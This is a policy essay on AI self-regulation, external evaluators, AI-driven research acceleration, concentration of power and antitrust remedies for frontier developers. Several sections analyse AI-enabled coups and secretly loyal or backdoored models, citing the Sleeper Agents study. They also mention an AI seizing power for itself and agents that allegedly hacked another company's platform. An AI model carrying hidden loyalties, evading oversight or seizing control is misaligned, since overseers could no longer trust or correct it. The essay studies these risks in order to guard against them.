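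METR meets the financial part of this standard better than Accenture does. Donors fund METR, and it doesn't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR says it does accept access and free model usage from several developers. Accenture could survive without Anthropic's fees, but it helps other businesses deploy AI and relies on Claude for its own work, so a finding that Claude was unsafe would be awkward for Accenture too.

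Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can remove non-public information, and it did so extensively in November. METR may disclose any removals and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material.

METR's listed work since September includes an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and testimony to the US Senate about incidents involving AI agents. METR's November finding that Anthropic had understated the acceleration of its research is good evidence that an evaluator with deep access can still disagree in public. But the finding did Anthropic little harm, because METR still rated the catastrophic risk as low. We don't yet know what would happen if METR's findings threatened a profitable launch.

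Deep access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own from earlier in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. An evaluator with an employee's access to an unreleased model is an attractive target. A developer may therefore have a sound reason to limit this access, but it should be able to name the specific files or systems it is protecting.

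### The race to the top and its critics

Speed is one of the best arguments for self-regulation. Anthropic had METR's staff working inside the company within five weeks of Amodei's essay, while Congress has spent years debating far simpler measures. Developers also know their models better than any legislator does, and they can change a test when it stops working. A statute that required the biology tests of 2024 would be of little use now that models pass most of them.

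Competition can also improve safety through a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. Amodei says the pressure to do so sometimes comes from customers and journalists as well as job candidates. There is evidence of such copying. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. Laws in California, New York and the EU later required developers to publish such frameworks.

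The same record suggests that the race to the top should work best for safeguards that are visible and fairly cheap. A job candidate can see whether a company has published a framework but can't see how well it protects its model weights, and the 16 companies scored worst on security. Amodei also admits that the strategy has a tension, because a leading company can do more to raise the others' safety standards but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

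Karpf rejects the whole approach. Amodei cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and that if they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the accounts of the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001, and quotes the writer SE Gyges, who complains that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

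The Enron comparison fits Accenture better than METR. Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and slightly more from selling it other services, so a harsh audit would have put both incomes at risk. METR has no such fees to lose, though it would lose its access, which may matter just as much to an organisation that exists to study frontier models. The pay gap is a bigger problem for METR. It would help to bar evaluators from joining a company for two years after assessing it, and to have all developers pay into a fund controlled by an independent body.

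METR corrected a misleading public claim without any legal power, so Karpf is too pessimistic when he says monitoring without government enforcement doesn't work at all. But the nuclear industry had much better conditions for self-regulation than AI does, and it still needed a regulator at Peach Bottom. It seems reasonable to rely on developers' promises to publish, test and report, where a breach is visible and developers give up little by keeping the promise, but a promise to hold back a valuable model in a close race needs to be legally enforceable.

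### A checklist for any commitment

Five tests cover most of what can go wrong with a promise.

| Test | What to ask | Stronger example | Weaker example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Could two honest readers disagree about whether the company broke it? | Hiring an external auditor by 31 December | Delaying a dangerous model unless the company no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Observable | How soon would outsiders notice a breach? | Publishing a risk report every three to six months | Protecting model weights by undisclosed methods |
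| Costly to break | What would the company lose, compared with what it would gain? | INPO grades that can raise a plant's insurance premium | An accord that is only "morally binding" |
| Externally checked | Who chooses, pays and can dismiss the checker, and what may it publish? | METR's reviews, without fees or a veto | An auditor that helped to design the controls |
| Hard to rewrite | Who has to agree to a change, and how much notice do others get? | A law that fixes the minimum standard | A security standard that the company narrows eight days before applying it |

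Applying the third test requires actual figures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer with $68 billion in annual revenue expects a new model to increase that by 5%. Releasing the model a month early would bring in about $283 million, so the penalty alone wouldn't deter the developer, though losing customers, a court order or a personal duty on directors might.

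The law can help more with the fifth test. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the document it publishes to comply with such laws. Anyone relying on a promise should check which document contains it, because a company may be free to rewrite its voluntary policy but liable for breaking the framework the law requires.

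A promise that fails one of these tests may still be sincere and worth having. But if a developer offers it in exchange for something, such as an antitrust exemption or the right to turn away a class of customers, the other side should first ask for the missing part. An exemption could end automatically if the developer weakens the promise, which would leave the developer free to change it but give it a strong reason not to.

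## Tracing the path from market power to political power

Making a promise legally binding helps only if the government can enforce it against the company. Officials who depend on a developer may hesitate to do so, even when the law is clear. Competition authorities rarely consider this danger because their usual tests measure harm to buyers.

### Three kinds of power

People who worry about powerful AI companies may be worried about their market share, their control over a capability that others need, or their power over public decisions. A company can have one of these without the others. A chatbot maker that serves 60% of consumers would have little power over them if they could easily switch to an equally good chatbot. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about fifty organisations, so the model's market share was tiny, but many others badly wanted access to it.

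The fear is that market power leads to political power and ends in concentration of power, where a few people or organisations can make decisions for a society without effective checks.

| Link | How it could work | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| From market share to capability | Revenue pays for chips and staff, and the leader's best model speeds up its research | Rivals with equal models, or access to the leader's model |
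| From capability to public decisions | Officials depend on the supplier, AI replaces people who might refuse orders, or a model secretly serves someone | Several suppliers, human consent for grave decisions, outside audits |
| From public decisions to market share | Officials favour a friendly developer or exclude an unfriendly one | Open bidding, and decisions that a court can review |

A government can also gain control of a capability outside the market, by ordering a developer to hand it over or by building its own.

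### How a lead can compound

Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and its best model doubles research speed. If the leader keeps the model private, it makes 24 months of progress in the next year, measured at the old speed, while the follower makes 12. The gap grows from 6 months of progress to 18. If the follower can buy the same model, both make 24 months of progress and the gap stays at 6. At the new speed, the follower needs only three months to reach the point where the leader is now.

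The most important assumption is that research effort turns into progress without bottlenecks, so that twice the effort produces twice the progress. Another assumption is that the follower learns nothing from the leader and builds no comparable model of its own during the year. That is doubtful, since a follower six months behind should have a similar model in six months.

Bottlenecks can shrink the gap a great deal. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so faster researchers may simply wait longer for chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

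*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing power available for research. Doubling *L* alone multiplies software progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46. If better software accounts for half of all progress and bigger training runs for the other half, overall progress speeds up by only 23%.

The table gives progress in months at the old speed.

| | Leader's progress in a year | Follower's progress | Gap after a year | Time for the follower to cover the gap |
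|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader keeps the model private | 24 | 12 | 18 | 18 months |
| The follower builds an equal model after six months | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 months |
| The follower buys the model | 24 | 24 | 6 | 3 months |
| The model is private but doubles only research labour | 15 | 12 | 9 | 9 months |

A follower that builds an equally capable model is still six months behind the leader. But each month now brings twice as much progress, so the leader's products are further ahead than before. If research keeps accelerating, the same six-month delay will give the leader a growing advantage.

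Greenblatt's formula also shows why revenue matters. A leader that doubles both its research labour and its computing power doubles its software progress, while a poorer rival with the same model gets only the 46% gain. Access to the model therefore helps less for a rival that can't also get chips. Limits on frontier development, like Fable 5's, also reduce that help.

### What METR found at Anthropic

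METR's November assessment is the best public evidence that AI speeds up a leading developer's research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

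Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. They also weaken the hopeful case in which a follower buys the leader's model, because the leader may be using a better one that it doesn't sell.

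METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Tadepalli suggests instead that a company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to give them more computing power to test those ideas. When he counts this, AI's share of the speed-up falls below half. If he is right, Anthropic's advantage depends more on money and chips than METR's estimate implies, and a rival would find it harder to catch up by buying a model.

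Doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026) reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that software would have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast, because bigger training runs supply part of the progress. If labour and computing power matter equally in research, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the current figure at perhaps 10.

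Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. That fits her estimate, but people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them slower.

Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Four days later, the company said it had crossed the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

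None of this shows that Anthropic is pulling away from its closest rivals, because METR studied only one company. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that the company tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than others did. Measuring a compounding lead would require the same internal data from OpenAI and Google. If those companies are speeding up too, the few leaders may be pulling away from everyone else together.

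### When a government depends on its supplier

A company can benefit from a government's dependence on it without threatening anyone. In 1949 the US Justice Department sued to separate AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, from its equipment maker, Western Electric. The Defense Department relied on both for military work and took AT&T's side, and a 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric. The Justice Department sued again in 1974. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged it to drop the case in 1981, but AT&T agreed to a break-up the following year.

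AT&T's importance to the military won it an advocate inside the government, but did not give it control of the government or protect it forever. Frontier developers could gain the same kind of advocate if an army or tax office builds its work around one model. Because models can also advise officials and carry out their orders, developers could gain a kind of influence that AT&T's telephone network did not provide.

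### Replacing people who can refuse

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, and they can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. If AI systems do the work of soldiers and officials and obey only the leader, the leader no longer needs anyone else's consent.

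The report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to use such systems to take power, even in an established democracy. A few of them might get exclusive access to these abilities, either because one developer is far ahead of the rest or because a handful of people inside that developer control its best model. A compounding lead would make it more likely that one developer gets far ahead, but competition between companies does not prevent a chief executive from using the company's strongest model without oversight.

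Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write and enforce rules against misuse and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. But buying from several providers doesn't help if all the models obey the same official. For grave decisions, such as using force against citizens, a law requiring several people to consent would be a stronger safeguard than another supplier.

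One reply to the report is that a leader who used AI to take over a country would have to trust it with enormous power and could no longer use people to keep it under control. An AI system with its own aims might then take power for itself. This risk makes AI-enabled coups more dangerous, but it may also deter a cautious leader from attempting one. A second reply is that if an AI system seized power and handed it to the person who had ordered the coup, this would be some evidence that developers had learned to make AI obedient. That would do little for the people under the new ruler, because making AI obedient doesn't settle whom it should obey.

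### Secret loyalties

A model could also appear to serve its users while secretly favouring someone else. An engineer or executive might train a model to behave normally until it gets a chance to help that person take power. An army that would refuse to buy a model openly loyal to a chief executive might buy one whose loyalty was hidden. As AI takes over more of the work of training new models, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to its successors.

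Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that hidden behaviour can survive ordinary safety training. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and the standard methods they tried failed to remove this behaviour. Their trigger was simple, but a model that served one person's political interests would have to recognise those interests in many different situations. That is probably harder to train, and it gives auditors more chances to notice something odd.

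Buying from several independent developers makes it less likely that all of a government's AI is disloyal, but more likely that some of it is. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of having built a disloyal model. A government that buys from one developer has a 2% chance that all its AI is disloyal. If it buys from three unrelated developers, the chance that all three models are disloyal falls to 0.02³, or one in 125,000, but the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to almost 6%. Using three developers is safer only if one disloyal model can't do much damage before the other models, or the people using them, detect it.

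### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest conflict so far between a government and a frontier developer was over the limits in Anthropic's contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused.

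The government could have bought from someone else. Instead, the president and Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for hostile foreign suppliers.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under one law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin also pointed to the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work with Anthropic, which didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage. On 25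 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, which defines the risk more broadly.

The courts differed more in their rulings than in their views of the facts. Anthropic told the appeals court that it loses access to Claude once the military deploys it and has no "kill switch", as Miller and Swift (2026) reported. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Lin had earlier accepted this, finding that the company could not alter or shut down the deployed model. The appeals judges replied that Anthropic still decides how each new version behaves, and that the military can't keep using models that "remain trapped in amber". They assumed that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law depends on what a supplier does rather than its motives.

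This reasoning describes a real form of power. A developer that can't change a model it has delivered still decides what the next one will refuse to do, and customers soon need the next one. The hidden safeguards in Fable 5 later showed that Anthropic could also weaken some answers without telling the customer, at least on its own servers. Thayer (2026) makes the government's case well in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters, who can remove a president for misusing AI, have no such power over Anthropic's board.

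The case against the government is at least as serious. Anthropic's two prohibitions covered tasks in which AI would replace people who might refuse, so they preserved a small part of the check that *AI-Enabled Coups* describes. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Cir. 2026), even though their employers stood to gain customers.

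The government also showed how much it depended on Claude. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon barred contractors from using the model while requiring the company to keep supplying it for up to six months. Each side could hurt the other, but only the government could do so by declaring the other a threat to national security. It gave Anthropic that designation despite depending on Claude, and the company said this could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts.

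The majority also excused the Pentagon from looking for a milder measure. It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude by every major contractor. If a dominant company had used that argument to exclude a rival, the argument would probably have failed the test of less restrictive alternatives.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

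### Wide or narrow access

Wide access to powerful AI prevents any one person from controlling it, but it also gives more people dangerous abilities. Limiting access to a few people keeps those abilities away from terrorists and careless users, but gives those few more power over everyone else.

An example with invented numbers shows why both effects can be large. Suppose each person who controls a powerful model has a 1% chance of using it to cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, and a separate 1% chance of joining an attempt to seize power. One person can cause the catastrophe alone, but a seizure of power succeeds only if more than half of the people who control such models take part, because the rest would resist.

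| Number who control a model | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a successful seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | About 0.001% |
| 100 | 63% | Practically zero |

Increasing the number of developers from one to five almost eliminates the danger of a seizure of power, but adding more, up to a hundred, mostly raises the risk of catastrophe. These figures depend on the five developers deciding independently. If one government can force all five to obey, the country faces the catastrophe risk of having five developers and the political risk of having only one. Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement concerns this situation.

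People who favor having a few well-guarded developers argue that only a rich company can protect its models from the most skilled thieves, and that nobody can recall a model once it is published. Anthropic's fear of helping less careful developers is a version of this view. The weakness of this view is that the public must trust those few developers, and inspectors may not see what executives do with unreleased models.

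People who want many developers distrust that bargain. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard argued that licensing AI models and restricting access to them would concentrate power in ways a society could not sustain. David Sacks similarly said that frontier AI was too powerful to centralise. Having many developers also gives defenders good tools and lets outsiders check claims about danger. The case for many developers is weakest for abilities where attack is much easier than defence, because many careful laboratories can't undo one release of a pathogen.

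Others prefer public control. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take over the most advanced AI work, and he doubted that a start-up could keep it secure. Elected officials also have a better claim than executives to decide how a country uses force. But a single government project would give control of the strongest AI to a government that already controls the army and the police. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, the research organisation behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, tentatively opposed merging Western projects into one for this reason.

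How widely access should be shared probably depends on the ability. Few people need a model that can design a pathogen, so restricting access to one takes away little freedom. Strategic planning and persuasion are most dangerous when only one side has them, which is a reason to give several independent institutions access. Help with AI research is the hardest case. A developer may build a lead that nobody can check if it keeps this ability private, but selling it to everyone also speeds up the least careful developers.

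## Choosing a remedy

An authority that objects to a developer's restriction has options between leaving it alone and opening the model to everyone. Possible remedies range from a notice on the user's screen to government control of prices, and the right one depends on what the developer did wrong.

| Remedy | Fault it fits | Main danger to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer secretly weakens some answers | Attackers learn when they have triggered a safeguard |
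| Notice, reasons and appeal | It often restricts the wrong people | Detailed reasons help people evade the filter |
| Equal treatment | It exempts itself without good cause | Its own safety research slows down too |
| Access duty with security conditions | It shuts out qualified rivals that have no other supplier | More organisations can leak or misuse the model |
| Separation | It keeps favouring its own products after milder orders | The supplier has more to gain from risky sales |
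| Public-utility regulation | No competitor or likely entrant limits its power | Refusing a dangerous customer takes longer |

### Disclosure and appeal

Under a disclosure rule, a developer would have to tell users whenever it deliberately gave them a worse answer than the model could produce. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes why a small company might need this. Ready's travel app uses ranking software he trained himself. If Claude gave him bad advice about it, he couldn't tell whether the model had made a mistake, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden policy had applied. With a notice, he would know when a policy had applied, and sending one would take Anthropic little effort once a filter had flagged the request.

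Apple had a similar problem with phones. In 2017 it released an update that slowed iPhones with worn batteries so that they wouldn't suddenly shut down. The reason was genuine, but owners who didn't know about the slowdown might buy a new phone when they only needed a new battery. In 2020 France fined Apple €25 million for not telling them, and Apple agreed to pay US states $113 million. By then Apple still used the safeguard but let owners check their battery's condition and turn the slowdown off.

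A developer can tell users that a safeguard was triggered without explaining how the safeguard works. If even that notice helps automated attacks, the developer could notify verified customers immediately and anonymous accounts a day later.

Appeals also take fairly little staff time. The hypothetical filter described earlier wrongly flagged 2,910 requests out of 10 million. If users appealed a tenth of those decisions and each review took 20 minutes, staff would spend 97 hours on them, and the developer would learn which innocent work its filter misclassifies as frontier development. A competitor that loses its whole account should be able to appeal to someone outside the company.

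### Equal treatment

If a developer forbids customers to use its model for frontier research, an authority could require equal treatment in one of two ways. It could bar the developer from using the model for that research too, which suits a restriction meant to slow the whole field. Or it could let the developer keep using the model for that research but require it to offer the same use to any rival with equally good safeguards, which suits a restriction motivated by fear of careless developers. The authority could let the developer choose, provided that the choice matched the reason the developer had given for the restriction.

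Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is a small step towards the first version, but the limit on Fable 5's customers has no end date.

A strict ban on internal use could hinder safety researchers, whose work often resembles frontier development. The second version avoids this problem but needs an independent auditor to compare the two companies' safeguards. Either version would give the developer a reason to draft its restriction narrowly, because it would share the burden of an unnecessarily broad one.

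### Access with security conditions

The 2002 court judgment against Microsoft shows how a duty to give competitors access can protect security. Microsoft had to share technical information that competitors needed to make their software work with Windows. It could withhold details such as encryption keys, and it could refuse to share sensitive security technology with companies that had a history of piracy or no reasonable business need for it. Three technical experts monitored its compliance.

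An AI developer could similarly insist on security controls, activity logs and a ban on resale. Setting the price is harder. A developer free to choose its own price can effectively refuse a rival by charging $1 billion, but the Supreme Court in *Trinko* thought judges were bad at setting prices. If the model is already on sale, the price other customers pay is a good guide, but a model that has never been sold has no such price. If computing capacity is short, serving the rival also means turning someone else away.

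### Separation and utility regulation

Separating a developer's model business from its software business removes the motive to exclude a rival. Suppose a developer earns $6 a month from each customer who uses its model through a rival's legal software, and $30 a month from each subscriber to its own legal software. Cutting off the rival is profitable if more than a fifth of the rival's customers switch to the developer, since 0.2 × $30 = $6. A separate company that only supplied the model would lose the $6 and gain nothing.

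Separation works for legal software but not for frontier research, where the product that a rival threatens is the next model. A supplier that can't train that model will soon have nothing worth supplying. Separation is also hard to reverse, so Barnett's objection to acting before anyone can identify significant harm to competition is strongest here. He notes that the Justice Department at one point wanted Google to report any investment it made in an AI company.

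A public utility must serve customers on fair terms at prices a regulator approves. Dean Ball has said that conduct like Anthropic's hidden limits invites this kind of regulation, though he opposes it. His opposition seems right for now, since several developers still compete and the market leader has recently changed.

Utility rules could also work against pacing. A traditional regulator lets the company collect

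operating costs + depreciation + *r* × *K*,

where *K* is the capital it has invested and *r* is the permitted rate of return. If *r* is 10%, which exceeds what the company pays to raise money, spending another $10 billion on chips raises its permitted profit by $1 billion a year. The developer would have a reason to buy more computing power just when safety might call for less. A fixed cap on prices would avoid this, but the developer could then increase its profit by cutting safety staff.

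### Which existing laws apply

US antitrust courts can order disclosure, access or even a breakup, but only after finding a violation, and they are unlikely to find one when a developer with 40% of the market acts alone. Regulating AI developers as utilities would almost certainly require a new statute. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down rules that treated internet providers much like utilities, because Congress had not given the regulator that power.

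Consumer-protection law is easier to use against secrecy than antitrust law, because it doesn't require proof of market power. The FTC can act against deceptive practices and against unfair ones, which cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Customers can hardly avoid a reduction in quality that the developer hides.

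The FTC is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages in October. The agency asked for marketing materials as well as documents on safeguards, so it can compare what the companies promised with what they did.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", large companies whose services other businesses need to reach their customers. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) names seven, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission decided not to add generative AI to the services the law covers. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, explains that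 an AI developer can become a gatekeeper only if its product fits an existing category, such as search engine or virtual assistant.

ChatGPT might fit the categories in the Digital Markets Act (DMA). In August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments and independent audits but not fair treatment of competitors. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) gives its number of search users as 159.1 million. Selling model access to software companies, which is much of Anthropic's business, fits the DMA's categories less well, though a regulator might try to call it cloud computing.

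In July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google under the DMA to open Android to rival AI assistants and share search data with competitors, according to Stan (2026), *EU forces Google to open Android under Digital Markets Act*. Google must share the data by January 2027 and give rival assistants the same access to Android as Gemini by July 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Google given a year to open up Android to other AI assistants*. It doesn't have to give rivals the Gemini model itself. The DMA also lets Google protect Android's security with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

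**The United Kingdom.** The Competition and Markets Authority can set rules for a firm with "strategic market status", which means substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. In October 2025 it gave Google this status in general search, including the AI summaries in search results but not the Gemini assistant. The authority must look at least five years ahead when judging whether power is entrenched, which is difficult for frontier models given that OpenAI lost its lead in business spending within two years. A designated firm can defend a restriction by its benefits to users, but that defence doesn't clearly cover non-users whom a safety measure might protect.

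Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced the *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 10 June with four co-sponsors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's fact sheet, *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, says the bill covers only platforms with at least $175 billion in average annual revenue that also reach about a third of US households or users. That would leave out Anthropic and OpenAI but probably include Google.

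The bill would forbid these platforms from enforcing their terms of service unfairly in ways that materially harm competition. It would also let them defend conduct necessary to protect safety, a clearer defence than US antitrust law offers. The fact sheet says only one thing about AI, that the bill wouldn't let officials "dictate AI development". Only federal agencies and state attorneys general could sue, so a start-up would have to persuade one of them to take its case. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the Miami Herald (2026) that the DMA had already forced several companies to delay AI tools in Europe.

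### The suit to halt frontier development

Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, want a much more drastic remedy. On 12 November 2026, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models.

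The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which, despite its name, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices of all kinds. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
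- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with OpenAI agents hacking another company's platform in July, a breach OpenAI allegedly discovered only days later. It then quotes the companies' own warnings. Amodei put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe.

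A court is well equipped to decide whether a company's agents broke into a computer, whether the company knew its controls were weak, and whether it misled the public. It could then forbid the company to run such agents with internet access until an outside expert had tested the controls. A judge is much less equipped to decide how fast AI should advance. The executives' warnings show that they knew of a danger, but a judge can't tell from their estimates which training run would be too risky. An order against five companies also wouldn't bind their competitors, in China or elsewhere. California judges can decline to apply the statute when a case would require them to settle complex policy questions, and the companies will probably ask them to do so.

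No court had ruled on the claims by 13 November. In a separate case, Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said it then paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny. The *Buist* plaintiffs, whose suit Scripps News covered, object to an alleged agreement to slow down. A developer could obey a court order to stop without making such an agreement, so the two suits don't necessarily conflict.

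### A worked case

Rowan, an invented developer, has a security model that can write working attacks on software. Government testers confirm the danger. Rowan supplies the model to 40 organisations but refuses six rival AI labs without giving reasons. Four of those labs have security as good as that of the 40 organisations, and two do not.

The product itself is dangerous, so some restriction on its sale is justified. But nobody can tell whether Rowan refused the labs because their security was poor or because they were rivals. The fault is how Rowan chose its customers, and an order to sell to everyone would remove a safeguard that works.

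Suppose a qualified customer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster by leaking or misusing the model, which is an expected cost of $1 million a year. An unqualified customer has a 1% chance, or an expected cost of $10 million a year. Admitting a lab benefits its users by $5 million a year. If Rowan had to sell to anyone, another 1,000 unqualified buyers would each bring a benefit of $1 million. The table compares three remedies with the present arrangement.

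| Who gets access | Added benefit | Added expected harm | Net yearly effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four qualified labs | $20 million | $4 million | +$16 million |
| All six labs | $30 million | $24 million | +$6 million |
| Anyone who pays | $1,030 million | $10,024 million | −$8,994 million |

Published criteria would admit the four qualified labs and remain the best choice unless reviewing applications costs more than $10 million a year. An independent reviewer should apply the criteria, partly because a lab would otherwise have to show its security arrangements and product plans to a competitor. The reviewer would give reasons for each refusal and could check whether the original 40 organisations meet the criteria.

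The arrangement should expire or come up for review within a year. If similar models became freely available and reduced the added harm to a twentieth of these figures, selling to anyone would become the best option.

A US antitrust court probably can't impose even the right remedy if Rowan lacks monopoly power and acted alone. The FTC might act if Rowan falsely advertised that it chose customers only for their security. Otherwise, the government could buy from Rowan only if it publishes its criteria for choosing customers, or Congress could make publication a condition of an antitrust exemption.

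### Emergency measures

Developers can object that notices, appeals and reviews take time, and that people may get hurt in the meantime. Anthropic used a version of this argument to explain why it first hid its limits on Fable 5. But the day after the launch, it promised visible limits within the week. Willison quotes the company as saying that the last part, reasons for refusals in one of its developer services, would follow "in the next few days". Disclosure therefore seems to have required days of extra work.

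A review of who gets access can take too long in an emergency, so a developer should be able to act first. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a newly discovered use of a model is causing $50 million of harm a day, and blocking it costs customers and rivals $1 million a day. The block prevents $5 million of expected harm a day, so waiting for permission would be a mistake. But if there was no danger, the block will have cost $14 million if a reviewer lifts it after two weeks, and $180 million if it stays in place without review for 180 days.

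A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension. An AI developer could similarly block a use at once, tell the affected customers, and give its evidence to a reviewer within three days. The block would lapse after two weeks unless the reviewer renewed it, and the developer couldn't declare a second emergency on the same evidence.

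Two weeks may still be too long for a small rival whose product depends on the model. If an older model doesn't pose the same danger, the developer should have to keep supplying it during the review.
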